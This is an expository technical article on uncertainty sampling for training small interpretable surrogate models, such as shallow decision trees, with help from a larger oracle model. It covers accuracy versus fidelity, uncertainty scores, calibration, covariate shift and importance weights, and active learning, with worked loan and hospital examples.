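# Uncertainty Sampling for Training Interpretable Surrogate Models

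## Surrogates, uncertainty scores and the choice of training points

Uncertainty sampling for interpretable surrogates is a family of machine-learning methods for building small models that people can read. A larger model, which doesn't have to be readable, assigns a probability to every possible answer for each example in a dataset. These probabilities distinguish the clear cases from the uncertain ones. A practitioner uses them to choose the small model's training examples, often favouring the uncertain cases.

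A lender might have a pool of 10,000 past loan records, each marked as repaid, repaid late or defaulted. The lender first trains a large, accurate classifier on this pool, such as a gradient boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. This is the *oracle*, and no loan officer could follow its working. The lender also wants a single decision tree, at most five questions deep. That tree is the *surrogate*, a small, readable model that learns with help from a larger one. Ordinarily, the lender would run a tree-building algorithm on all 10,000 records. It could instead run the same algorithm on a selection from them, in which some records appear several times and others never appear.

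The choice of training points can matter a good deal. Ghose and Ravindran (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Using an Oracle*, illustrate this on a small two-dimensional dataset with two classes. They score models by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive calls that are correct with the share of real positives it finds. Their oracle scores 0.84. A tree of depth 5 scores 0.63 when trained on the original data and 0.77 when trained on a sample chosen using the oracle's uncertainty. The algorithm, data and size limit are the same in both cases, so the choice of points alone closes about two thirds of the gap between the tree and the oracle. This is a toy problem, so it is weak evidence of how large a gain to expect elsewhere. The method tunes how often each level of uncertainty appears in the sample, rather than just picking the most uncertain points.

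### Why cap the size

Small models are usually less accurate because a short tree or a formula with few terms cannot represent a complicated pattern. Statisticians call the resulting error bias. The usual reason for capping size anyway is that a person can follow a small model. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) calls a model simulatable if a person can reason through its entire decision process unaided. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 end points, and a person following it checks at most five conditions for any one loan, compared with as many as fifty in a tree of depth 50.

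The measure of size depends on the kind of model. For a tree it may be the depth or the number of leaves, and for a linear model the number of non-zero terms. *Data Selection* (Ghose, 2022) also works with classifiers that compare a new case to stored examples, where size is the number of examples stored. There is no agreed size at which a model stops being readable. Ghose and Ravindran remark that some people might accept a tree of depth 15 while others would stop at 10.

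User studies partly support the cap. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues gave people sets of two, five or ten rules that recommended food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Each extra rule added roughly a second to response times, and people rated the longer sets harder to use, but length had no clear effect on accuracy. The researchers suspect this is because their instructions put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty showed up in response times instead. Newly defined concepts inside the rules slowed people more than length did, by about 20 seconds compared with 10, so a count of rules or leaves misses part of what makes a model hard to read.

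*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger series of experiments, with 3,800 participants. People estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that had either two or eight features, with its coefficients visible or hidden. All versions gave matching predictions. Participants who saw the visible two-feature model were the best at guessing what the model would predict, which supports the case for small models. But they were no more inclined to follow the model when following it would have helped. In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients were also worse at correcting the model's gross overestimate for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The visible eight-feature model came out worst on several measures, which the researchers attributed to information overload.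 People can therefore predict a small model's behaviour more easily, but it is much less clear that they make better decisions with one.

A model can also be too simple. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) compared short explanations with complete ones on different tasks. In simulations, short explanations worked best for predicting a model's output when the simulated user could do little arithmetic. Complete explanations worked best for checking whether a decision had relied on a forbidden feature, because the feature's weight was often small and short explanations left it out. The second result held among the better-performing half of the human participants, though there were only about ten people per condition. According to Lage and colleagues, a 2013 study of recommender systems by Kulesza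 and colleagues similarly found that people needed fairly complete explanations to form an accurate picture of the system.

Shrinking a model until it performs poorly therefore defeats the purpose. It makes more sense to fix a size that the intended reader can handle and then maximize the model's performance at that size.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Performance is ambiguous, though, because there are two things a surrogate might be trying to match. *Accuracy* is agreement with the true labels. *Fidelity* is agreement with the oracle's predictions, whether or not these are right. On a test set of *n* points:

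- accuracy = (points where the surrogate's prediction equals the true label) / *n*
- fidelity = (points where the surrogate's prediction equals the oracle's prediction) / *n*

*Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) uses the second formula to score a three-level decision tree against the model it stands in for. Papers don't always use "accuracy" and "fidelity" in the same way. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021), for instance, uses both for agreement with the larger model, so a reported "accuracy" is sometimes a measure of fidelity.

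A surrogate's fidelity to the oracle can differ widely from its accuracy. Suppose an oracle with 84% accuracy and a surrogate with 80% accuracy each classify the same 100 test loans into two classes. If the surrogate also misclassifies all 16 loans that the oracle gets wrong, they disagree on only four loans and fidelity is 96%. If they never misclassify the same loan, they disagree on 36 loans and fidelity is 64%.

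*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) describes a linear surrogate that closely imitated a neural network but predicted medical insurance costs less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data. On the true costs, the network reached an R² of 0.87, where 1 means a perfect fit, and the directly trained linear model reached 0.78. The surrogate matched the network's outputs with an R² of 0.92 but reached only 0.67 on the true costs. This result comes from one dataset and one kind of surrogate, so it shows that high fidelity does not guarantee accuracy, but not how often the gap between them is this large.

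Whether a surrogate should aim for fidelity or accuracy depends on its use. An auditor who wants to know how the oracle treats applicants needs fidelity, including fidelity to its errors. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, points out that a surrogate may faithfully reproduce its target's mistakes, so researchers must assess the two properties separately. A lender who wants to replace the oracle with the tree needs accuracy. *When stakes are high* (2020) considers this kind of replacement and scores its surrogates on both fidelity and accuracy. Ghose and Ravindran aim only for accuracy, and they use the oracle's uncertainty but discard its predicted labels.

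Both measures also depend on the test points. Even if the lender trains the tree on a selection skewed toward difficult loans, the test set must keep the original mix of easy and difficult loans, because the tree will be used on that mix.

### Three uncertainty scores

An *uncertainty score* turns the oracle's probabilities for one point into a single number that is high when the oracle is unsure. Write *p*₁ for the highest class probability, *p*₂ for the second highest, and so on down to *p*ₖ, where *k* is the number of classes. Three scores are common:

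- least confidence = 1 − *p*₁
- margin uncertainty = 1 − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)
- normalised entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ) / log *k*

Least confidence uses only the probability of the most likely class, while margin uncertainty uses the gap between the two highest class probabilities. Entropy uses the probabilities of all the classes, and dividing it by log *k*, where *k* is the number of classes, keeps it between 0 and 1.

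With two classes the choice makes no difference to the ranking. As Nguyen, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *How to measure uncertainty in uncertainty sampling for active learning*, note, all three scores then put the points in the same order. The reason is that *p*₂ is just 1 − *p*₁, so only one number is free to vary. With three classes the scores can contradict each other, as they do for these two loans:

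| Probabilities (repaid, late, defaulted) | Least confidence | Margin uncertainty | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.46, 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Margin uncertainty ranks the first loan as less certain, while the other two scores rank the second as less certain. For the first loan, repaid and late are almost equally likely, and default is nearly ruled out. One outcome is somewhat more likely than the others for the second loan, but neither of the remaining two is clearly more likely than the other.

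Ghose and Ravindran chose the margin because they wanted a high score whenever the oracle gives its top two classes nearly equal probability, however many other classes it rules out. The scores differ more as the number of classes grows, and one of their datasets has 26. With 26 classes, a tie between two scores 1.00 on margin uncertainty, 0.50 on least confidence and only 0.21 on normalised entropy, so a rule that favoured high entropy could miss such a point. Ghose and Ravindran add that no score is best for every purpose.

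### Calibration

All three formulas use the oracle's probabilities without adjusting them, which is safe only if the oracle is *calibrated*, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the points to which a model assigns a class with probability 0.8, about 80% should belong to that class (Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu, 2025, *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*).

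An accurate model can fail this test. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, the oracle assigns its predicted class a probability of 0.95 for a group of loans but is right on only 70% of them. Its margin uncertainty is 0.10, whereas calibrated probabilities would give 0.60, so a sampler that selects uncertain points will leave these loans out.

How much harm this does depends on the form of the error. If a two-class oracle is overconfident everywhere to the same degree, the scores shrink but their order stays the same, and a rule such as "take the 500 least certain loans" selects the same 500. A rule based on the values themselves, such as one that draws a fifth of the sample from scores above 0.8, selects different ones. Uneven errors are worse because they change the order. Bui and colleagues deliberately produced such errors on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by rescaling the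 model's raw outputs by a random amount for each image. They then selected images by least confidence. The classifier was less accurate than one that used their calibration-aware method, and they attribute the difference to the selection of uninformative images. Most trained models have milder errors than random rescaling produces, so the experiment is better evidence of how the harm arises than of its usual size.

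Ghose and Ravindran calibrate their oracles before computing any scores. This is a sensible precaution because the oracles score the same records they were trained on, and a flexible model can be far too confident about such records.

### Whose uncertainty, and whose labels

Two choices separate the methods in this family: whose uncertainty ranks the points, and who labels them.

In the lender's case, the oracle's uncertainty scores rank the points, and the true labels are already available. *Supervised uncertainty sampling* trains the surrogate on the points with the highest uncertainty, using their true labels. A *learned sampling distribution* uses the same scores and labels, but tunes how often to draw points at each level of uncertainty so that the surrogate performs best on held-out data.

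Often the data are unlabelled. A hospital, for example, may have thousands of scans but only enough of a radiologist's time to diagnose two hundred. With no large trained model to consult, the learner ranks the scans by its own uncertainty, and an *annotator*, the person or process that supplies true labels on request, labels the ones it selects. This is called active learning. The term "oracle" can confuse newcomers to this literature. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, uses it for whoever answers the learner's queries, such as a human annotator, while Ghose and Ravindran use it only for a model.

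In *oracle-labelled sampling*, the oracle's predictions also serve as the labels for the chosen training points. These labels take almost no effort to obtain, and the oracle can label invented inputs as well as real ones. But they pass the oracle's mistakes on to the surrogate, which suits an auditor studying the oracle better than a lender who needs accurate predictions.

The preference for uncertain points rests on the geometrical intuition that points near a class boundary help most in locating it. A class boundary is where the most probable class changes, so the top two probabilities are equal there and margin uncertainty is exactly 1. A tree with five questions has only a few cuts to place, and loans near the boundary do more to settle where they should go than loans that are obviously sound or obviously hopeless. Nofshin and colleagues fitted their explanations to 500 points from near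 a model's decision boundary because they considered such points the most informative about its behaviour. Ghose and Ravindran treat uncertainty as a general substitute for information about the boundaries, with the advantage that any classifier with probabilistic outputs can supply it.

The substitute is imperfect. An oracle may be uncertain across a whole region because identical inputs there have different labels or because its training data included too few similar cases. A sharp boundary may also be too intricate to trace with five questions.

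## Why the choice of training points changes what a small model learns

The usual advice is to train a model on the same mix of cases it will be used on. Favoring uncertain points deliberately breaks this rule, since a tree trained mostly on borderline loans will still have to classify the easy ones. In an earlier paper, *Interpretability with Accurate Small Models* (2019), Ghose and Ravindran presented their results as a challenge to the rule. The rule holds for some training algorithms and fails for others, and some notation helps distinguish them.

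### Two distributions and two losses

The share of the original data with input *x* is *p*(*x*), and the share of the surrogate's training sample with that input is *q*(*x*). An uncertainty score depends only on the inputs, so a lender who selects loans by their scores changes how often each kind of loan appears, but not how often loans of that kind default. Statisticians call this change *covariate shift*.

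For a candidate model *f*, let *L*(*f*, *x*) be its average training loss on points with input *x*, and let *S*(*f*, *x*) be the share of those points that it misclassifies. Summing over all inputs:

- training looks for the *f* that minimizes Σ *q*(*x*) *L*(*f*, *x*)
- the test error of *f* is Σ *p*(*x*) *S*(*f*, *x*)

The two lines use different distributions and, usually, different losses. For example, a least-squares fit minimizes squared error, while the lender counts wrong decisions. It helps to first consider the effect of *q* when the training loss is also the score.

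The effect of choosing different training points depends on whether the family of models contains the truth. A family is *well specified* if one of its members, *f*₀, gives the correct class probabilities at every input. Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the label that occurred. *Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024) proves that, under this loss, *f*₀ is the best model in a well-specified family for any input distribution *q*. At each input *x*, the difference in expected loss, *L*(*f*, *x*) − *L*(*f*₀, *x*), equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities from *f* are from the true ones and is never negative. Since *f*₀ has the lowest expected loss at every input, it also has the lowest average loss however the inputs are weighted. The choice of *q* affects only the variance, which is how much the fitted model changes from one finite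 sample to another.

Small surrogates are almost never well specified. A tree with five questions will make errors somewhere, and *q* determines how much errors in each region count, so changing *q* may change which tree is best. In *Active learning for misspecified generalized linear models*, Bach showed that for misspecified models in a class that includes logistic regression, sampling from another distribution generally leaves a bias that collecting more points doesn't remove.

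*Active Learning in Approximately Linear Regression* (Sugiyama, 2006) derives the size of this bias for linear models. Suppose the true function is *g*(*x*) + *δr*(*x*), where *g* is the best approximation in the family under *p*, *r* is the shape of the remaining error, and *δ* is its size. With ordinary least squares on *n* points drawn from *q*, the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, but the squared bias stays on the order of *δ*².

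Even a slight misfit can matter. In *Active Learning for Misspecified Models*, Sugiyama fitted quadratic curves to 100 noisy points from the function 1 − *x* + *x*² + *δx*³, where *δ* controlled how wrong the quadratic was. One procedure drew the points from *p*. Another chose a wider or narrower *q* that would minimize the variance if the quadratic were correct. A variant also weighted the points, as explained below. The table gives the average test error, multiplied by 1,000.

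| Training points | *δ* = 0 | *δ* = 0.04 | *δ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from *p* | 2.60 | 2.62 | 6.87 |
| Drawn from a chosen *q*, unweighted | 1.34 | 3.27 | 303 |
| Drawn from a chosen *q*, weighted | 1.99 | 2.02 | 5.94 |

When the quadratic was exactly right, choosing the points roughly halved the error. At *δ* = 0.04 the true curve looks almost the same, yet the unweighted procedure already did worse than leaving *p* alone. At *δ* = 0.5 its error was 44 times as large as the error from leaving *p* alone, in large part because the procedure could spread the points up to 2.5 times as widely as the original data, and a cubic term grows fastest far from the centre. A shallow tree would be unlikely to fail this badly.

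### A case where uncertain points mislead

It can still fail badly. Suppose 90% of loans are ordinary and their label always equals a yes-or-no feature, *a*. The other 10% carry a marker. For these loans, *a* is irrelevant, and another yes-or-no feature, *b*, matches the label 60% of the time. Each feature is "yes" for half the loans, and *a*, *b* and the marker are independent of one another. The surrogate is a tree with a single split.

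On the full data, the possible splits have these accuracies:

- *a*: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%
- *b*: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 51%
- the marker: 50%

The algorithm picks *a*. An accurate oracle is certain about every ordinary loan and gives the marked ones probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so choosing the least certain tenth of the data as training points selects exactly the marked group. Within that group, *b* is right 60% of the time and *a* only 50%. A tree trained there splits on *b* and classifies only 51% of all loans correctly, because the uncertain loans follow a different rule from the rest and a single split can represent only one rule.

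Adding a modest number of ordinary loans to the sample is enough to make the algorithm choose *a* again. If a share *u* of the sample comes uniformly from all the data and the rest from the marked group, ordinary loans make up 0.9*u* of the sample. On this sample, *a* has an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.45*u* and *b* has 0.6 − 0.09*u*. The two are equal at *u* = 0.1/0.54, or about 0.185. Above that value, the algorithm chooses *a*, and accuracy on the original data rises from 51% to 95%. Ghose and Ravindran's method tunes a uniform share of this kind along with other quantities.

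The best two-level tree splits on the marker first, then uses *a* for ordinary loans and *b* for marked ones. It gets 96% right, and no classifier can do better with these features. Its prediction is the best available at every input, so it is the best tree under any *q* that includes both groups. No one-level tree can make all of these predictions. This fits Ghose and Ravindran's experiments, where the gains from choosing *q* were mostly largest for small models and faded as the models grew.

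Bach found the same kind of failure in simulations with clusters of points in two dimensions. A logistic model that always requested the label of its most uncertain point made more errors than one trained on random points, and it converged to the wrong parameters. Bach also calculated how much a new point at each location would help. The most useful locations lay close to the line of greatest uncertainty, but a new point on some stretches of that line, such as where it crossed a central cluster, would have made the model worse.

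### Correcting the sample with weights

The standard repair for a skewed sample is to multiply each training point's loss by the *importance weight* *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). Points that the sample contains too often then count for less, and points that it contains too rarely count for more. The correction works because *q* cancels:

Σ *q*(*x*) × [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *L*(*f*, *x*) = Σ *p*(*x*) *L*(*f*, *x*)

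In the loan example, suppose 10% of the draws are uniform. Ordinary loans make up 9% of the sample instead of 90%, so each gets a weight of 10. Marked loans make up 91% instead of 10% and get a weight of about 0.11. With these weights the algorithm picks *a*, although without them it would pick *b*.

Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) showed that this ratio is the best possible weight for a misspecified model when the sample is very large. Equal weights are best for a well-specified model, and at moderate sample sizes the best weights lie in between. The curve-fitting results above fit this pattern, since weighting raised the error from 1.34 to 1.99 when the quadratic was right and cut it from 303 to 5.94 when the quadratic was badly wrong. In Sugiyama's tests on eight more realistic regression datasets, the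 weighted method beat random selection on all eight, while the unweighted method failed to beat it on five. According to the theory in Sugiyama's 2006 paper, weighting reduces the squared bias from the order of *δ*² to that of *δ*²/*n*, so more data now removes it. But the theory covers models that are nearly right, and a very shallow tree may be too far from the truth for it to apply.

In a weighted sample of 400 loans with 10% drawn uniformly, about 36 ordinary loans carry 90% of the total weight, so the fitted model depends heavily on which 36 are drawn. Bach therefore limits how much the weights may vary and searches for a compromise between the weights already in use and the full correction.

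Weighting cannot correct for a region that *q* leaves out. Without uniform draws, *q*(*x*) is zero for every ordinary loan, so those loans drop out of the left-hand sum and the sample contains none of them to weight. The marked loans all get the same weight, and the algorithm picks *b* as before. This is why Sugiyama's theory requires the training distribution to be positive everywhere. A rule that takes only the least certain tenth of the data violates this condition, but adding even a small share of uniform draws is enough to meet it.

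A more basic problem with using weights for surrogates is that, with enough data, full weighting leads to the same model as training on the original distribution. That may suit a hospital that pays for each label, since it can reach that model with fewer labels. But the lender already has every label and could have trained on all 10,000 records. A skewed selection can give the lender a better tree only through the shift in distribution that the weights remove.

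### Where an improvement can come from

Shifting the training distribution from *p* to *q* cannot improve on an algorithm that already finds the model with the lowest test error under *p*. For example, if the algorithm finds the best tree of depth 5, training on a sample from *q* would still produce a tree of depth 5, and its test error under *p* could not be lower.

Real algorithms fall short of this ideal in three ways, which is why *q* can help. First, they train on a finite sample rather than on *p* itself, so a different selection may happen to give a better or more stable result. This gap closes as the data grow. Second, the algorithm may minimize a loss that differs from the score. Third, it may fail to find the minimum. The last two problems can persist however much data there is.

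### A training loss that differs from the score

Four points are enough to show the effect of using the wrong loss. Suppose *x* takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 10 equally often, with labels 0, 0, 1 and 1. A *linear probability model* fits a straight line to these labels by least squares and predicts class 1 wherever the line is above 0.5.

A least-squares line always passes through the average of the data, here *x* = 3.25 and a label of 0.5. It therefore crosses 0.5 at 3.25 and misclassifies *x* = 2. The point at *x* = 10 causes this error, although its class is never in doubt. Moving that point to 100 would shift the crossing to 25.75.

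A line trained only on *x* = 1 and *x* = 2 passes through both points exactly, crosses 0.5 at *x* = 1.5, and classifies all four points correctly. These two points lie on either side of the change of label, where an oracle is likely to be least sure. Measured by the training loss, the line fits the original data badly. At *x* = 10 it predicts 9 where the label is 1, and its mean squared error over the four points is 16.25, compared with 0.13 for the first line. But the score counts only wrong decisions, so these errors don't affect it. Choosing the training points would not have helped an algorithm that directly picked the cut with the fewest errors, because it would have found 1.5 from all four points.

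Mussmann and Liang (2018) generalized this idea in *Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* to explain why a classifier trained on a few uncertain points sometimes beats one trained on all the data. For example, in the 1994 paper that introduced uncertainty sampling, Lewis and Gale found that training on 999 selected examples gave a better average F-score than training on all 319,463 in six of ten categories.

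When a class boundary moves slightly, only the points next to it change sides, so only they affect how the error rate changes. A loss such as logistic loss is easier to minimize than the error rate, but points far from the boundary can also affect the fitted model, as the point at 10 did. Near the boundary, the loss is almost a straight line, so a given small change in the model's score changes the loss by nearly the same amount for every point there. If an algorithm adds only points from this narrow band, on average they move the model in the direction that lowers the error rate.

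In Mussmann and Liang's analysis, adding one point to the training set changes the fitted parameters by the negative gradient of that point's loss, multiplied by a matrix. For a randomly drawn point, the expected gradient is that of the average training loss. For a point drawn from the uncertain band, it points in the same direction as the gradient of a smoothed version of the error rate. Training on uncertain points therefore approximately minimizes the error rate, even though the algorithm still minimizes the same training loss on the points it has. The result is exact only if the loss is linear near the decision boundary, and logistic loss adds a small error.

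Uncertainty sampling can settle in a poor local minimum of the error rate, where every small change increases the error although a better solution exists elsewhere. Mussmann and Liang built a two-dimensional dataset from four clusters, on which a straight boundary had four local minima, with error rates of about 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. Logistic regression trained on random points reached about 20%. With uncertainty sampling, it reached any of the four, depending on the two labelled points it started from. On most of 22 real datasets, and for most sizes of the starting set, uncertainty sampling had a higher average error than random sampling, though larger starting sets made the outcome more stable.

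These results concern a linear model that selects points by its own uncertainty, so the band of points it selects moves with its boundary. An oracle's uncertainty scores stay fixed around the oracle's boundary, so they focus training on points near the surrogate's boundary only where the two boundaries are close. The theorem therefore explains how targeting can help a surrogate but does not guarantee that it will.

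The surrogates that Ghose and Ravindran tested have this mismatch. They fitted linear probability models, which minimize squared error, but scored them on *macro F1*, the unweighted average of the per-class F1 scores. They also limited the number of terms with least angle regression, which adds features one at a time and so may not find the best small set.

### Training that looks one step ahead

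CART, the standard algorithm for building decision trees, is similarly short-sighted. It chooses the split that best separates the classes at the current step, then repeats the process within each branch without revisiting earlier choices. Ghose and Ravindran suggest that such shortcuts are why small models can improve at all. They observe that CART rarely produces a tree of depth 5 with all 32 possible end points, even when the data require them.

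Another small example shows how a different sample can help. The label is 1 when two yes-or-no features, *c* and *d*, differ, and 0 when they agree. A third feature, *e*, matches the label 60% of the time. A two-level tree that splits on *c* and then on *d* classifies every point correctly. But on balanced data neither *c* nor *d* separates the classes by itself, so CART splits on *e* first, and its two-level tree is only 60% accurate. If the sample instead contains four times as many points with *d* = 0 as with *d* = 1, *c* alone matches the label 80% of the time. CART then splits on *c* first and *d* second, and the resulting tree classifies all the original data correctly.

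Uncertainty scores could not have identified that sample. An accurate oracle gives every point here the same score, so no distribution over scores can favour *d* = 0. Greedy training leaves room for improvement, but the oracle's uncertainty doesn't always identify the training points that would achieve it.

An experiment by Ghose gives cleaner evidence that the training algorithm itself is a source of error. The task was to explain clusters that another algorithm had already found, using a tree with one end point per cluster. The score was the average squared distance between each point and the centre of its group in the tree. CART doesn't minimize this distance, and it did poorly without help. With a tuned training distribution, its average rank was between those of two algorithms designed for the task. Ghose trained and scored the trees on the same points, so better generalization cannot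 explain the improvement. The tuned distribution must instead have offset CART's greedy search or its mismatched loss, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Ghose picked the five datasets because CART was known to do badly on them, so the size of the improvement is not typical.

Provably optimal trees could separate the explanations, because they remove the greedy search. Finding such a tree is computationally hard, but recent algorithms can do it for datasets with hundreds of thousands of points. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) compared optimal and greedy trees on 109 real datasets. Optimal trees were smaller and more accurate on average. One major advantage was that they could maximize accuracy directly, whereas greedy algorithms have to use a substitute such as Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the classes are within a branch.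 At a fixed depth, the greedy tree did not match the optimal one even as the data grew, so small samples don't fully explain the gap.

The shortfall may be small, though. Bertsimas and Dunn earlier estimated that optimal trees are on average one to two percentage points more accurate than CART trees, and van der Linden and colleagues argue that even this holds only when both trees have the same depth limit. If the estimate is about right, a better training sample can recover only a point or two of accuracy for a typical tree, although it can recover more on some datasets.

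The natural test would be to train optimal trees both on the original data and on a sample chosen using an oracle's uncertainty. If the trees maximize the score used to evaluate them, the chosen sample should keep only the advantage that finite data allow. No published study seems to have made this comparison, and none of the five questions that van der Linden and colleagues posed concerns the choice of training points. The software needed for it exists, and *Fast Optimization of Weighted Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) describes how to train optimal trees on weighted data, either directly or by drawing an unweighted sample from it.

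## Choosing points when labels must be bought

Unlike the lender, the hospital with its undiagnosed scans has to pay for every label. It also has no oracle, because it lacks the labels to train an accurate large model. It therefore has to use whatever model it trains on the first few diagnoses to choose which scans to label next. Much of what researchers know about training on uncertain points comes from this setting, where they also first tested using one model to choose training points for a more readable one.

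### The query loop

An idealized case shows how choosing which points to label can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose scans are healthy if a single measurement is below some cut-off and unhealthy if it is above. Dasgupta points out in *Two faces of active learning* that a learner with randomly chosen labels needs about 1/*ε* of them to get the error down to *ε*. A learner that chooses its questions can sort the scans by that measurement and repeatedly ask about the middle one of those that remain, ruling out half of them with each answer. That takes about log₂(1/*ε*) labels, so getting the error down to one in a million takes about 20 labels instead of about a million.

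Real scans have many measurements and no clean cut-off. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, proposed a rougher procedure in the same spirit and named it uncertainty sampling:

1. Label a small starting batch and train a classifier on it.
2. Apply the classifier to every unlabelled example.
3. Have the annotator label the few examples whose class is least certain.
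4. Retrain on all the labels so far and go back to step 2, until the budget runs out.

The starting batch is usually random. Lewis and Gale couldn't rely on that, because each category they studied contained only between 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 200 of their newswire headlines. If one headline in 1,000 belongs to a category, a random batch of 500 contains no members about 61% of the time. They started each run with three known members instead. They then labeled four headlines in each of 249 rounds, two with a predicted probability just above 0.5 and two just below, bringing the total to 999 labels.

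In most of the ten categories, random sampling needed 100,000 or more labels to match what the loop achieved with fewer than 1,000. In some cases it needed 500 times as many. The rarity of the categories probably explains much of this difference, since nearly all the titles in a random sample obviously don't belong.

The F-score also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of at least a tenth of its average in several categories. This was partly because an unrepresentative set of three starting titles could delay the discovery of other members for a long time. Where the loop beat training on the full data, Lewis and Gale suspected the cause was their own feature selection, which kept several thousand words when given every title, probably too many. Mussmann and Liang later offered another explanation, that uncertain points steer training toward a lower error rate. The experiment can't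 distinguish between the two.

### How the loop gets stuck

A classifier trained on a few labels can be confidently wrong about a region it has never seen, and the loop will then never ask about that region. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, call this *sampling bias* and illustrate it with points on a line. The points lie in four separate blocks:

| Block, from left to right | Share of the data | Labels |
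|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | all negative |
| Second | 5% | all positive |
| Third | 5% | left half negative, right half positive |
| Fourth | 45% | all positive |

The classifier is a single cut, with everything to its left negative and everything to its right positive. The possible positions have these errors:

- between the first and second blocks: 2.5%, from the negative half of the third block
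- between the second and third blocks: 5% + 2.5% = 7.5%
- in the middle of the third block: 5%, from the whole of the second block
- between the third and fourth blocks: 5% + 2.5% = 7.5%

A small random batch is likely to come entirely from the two large blocks. The first cut then falls about halfway between them, inside the third block. The least certain point is next to the cut, so the annotator labels a point in the third block, and the same happens in every later round. The loop settles on the cut with 5% error and never reaches the one with 2.5%, however many labels the hospital pays for. Importance weights can't fix this, because the sample contains no points from the second block to weight.

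Mussmann and Liang explain the failure as a local minimum of the error rate, separated from the better cut by a peak at 7.5%. The practical remedy is to start with more random points. Ten random points miss the second block entirely 60% of the time, but 100 miss it only 0.6% of the time. Mussmann and Liang warn against the common practice of starting with one point per class.

Even with an oracle, sampling only the least certain points could leave out the second block, because the oracle would be rightly certain about it. This kind of sampling also left out the ordinary loans in the single-split example.

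Some methods avoid the trap by design. The one Dasgupta describes keeps every cut that fits the labels so far, instead of committing to a single classifier, and requests a label whenever those cuts disagree about a point. After a few labels from the two large blocks, every cut between them still fits the labels. These cuts disagree about the second block, so the method requests labels there. With noisy labels, it keeps every classifier whose error so far is close to the lowest.

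Dasgupta and Hsu instead group the unlabelled points into clusters, label random points within each cluster, and label more points in clusters that turn out to be mixed. This worked very well for finding rare classes. On a dataset with seven classes, the smallest making up 0.014% of the points, their method needed 880 labels to find an example of each class, while random sampling needed more than 8,000. For ordinary classification the advantage was less clear. On handwritten digits and on four pairs of internet newsgroups, their method beat random sampling, but so did the simple loop, and on the digits the loop overtook their method after a little more than 2,000 labels. So the trap is real, but there are many datasets where it doesn't arise.

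### Noise and the size of the saving

Even when the loop reaches the right classifier, it may not need many fewer labels than random sampling. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, define *data efficiency* as the number of labels needed to reach a given error with random sampling, divided by the number needed with uncertainty sampling. With a data efficiency of 5, the hospital would need a fifth as many diagnoses as with random sampling.

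The first test of the loop used two round clouds of points, one per class. Data efficiency never reached 1.1 when the clouds overlapped so much that no classifier could get below about 21% error, but it exceeded 5 when they were far enough apart to bring the lowest possible error down to about 1%.

In a logistic regression, a point's label helps locate the boundary in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's probability that the point is positive. This is 0.25 at the boundary, where *p* = 0.5, but only about 0.01 where *p* = 0.99, so one label at the boundary contributes as much as about 25 labels at such a point. Under random sampling, the expected contribution of each label is proportional to the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the data.

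For a calibrated model this average is tied to the error rate, Err. The chance of an error at a point is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. Multiplying it by the larger of the two, which is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, gives *p*(1 − *p*). The average therefore lies between Err/2 and Err. Dividing 0.25 by these two limits gives the result:

1/(4 Err) < data efficiency < 1/(2 Err)

Choosing uncertain points instead of random ones reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 5 to 10 when the best classifier has an error of 5%, but only by a factor of 1 to 2 when its error is 25%. When the error is higher, more of the random points are already uncertain, so there is less to gain by seeking such points out.

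The proof assumes that the number of labels grows without limit and that the pool of unlabelled points grows even faster. It also assumes that the learner first trains on a random batch, then draws nearly all its remaining points from next to the resulting boundary. The logistic model must be calibrated overall and correct in a thin slab around the boundary. These two conditions guarantee that chosen and random points lead to the same classifier, so the theorem rules out sampling bias by assumption. The upper limit also requires the data to be symmetric across the boundary and the position along it to be independent of the distance from it.

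Mussmann and Liang found that the relationship held reasonably well on real data. They used 21 datasets with at least 10,000 points and fewer than 100 features, and gave each method 1,000 labels, the first 100 for randomly chosen points. Data efficiency and 1/Err had a correlation of 0.79 and a rank correlation of 0.67. On every dataset with an error below 10%, data efficiency was at least 3. The sample leaves out some of uncertainty sampling's best results, because they excluded four other datasets, including two on which uncertainty sampling beat training on all the data by at least a percentage point.

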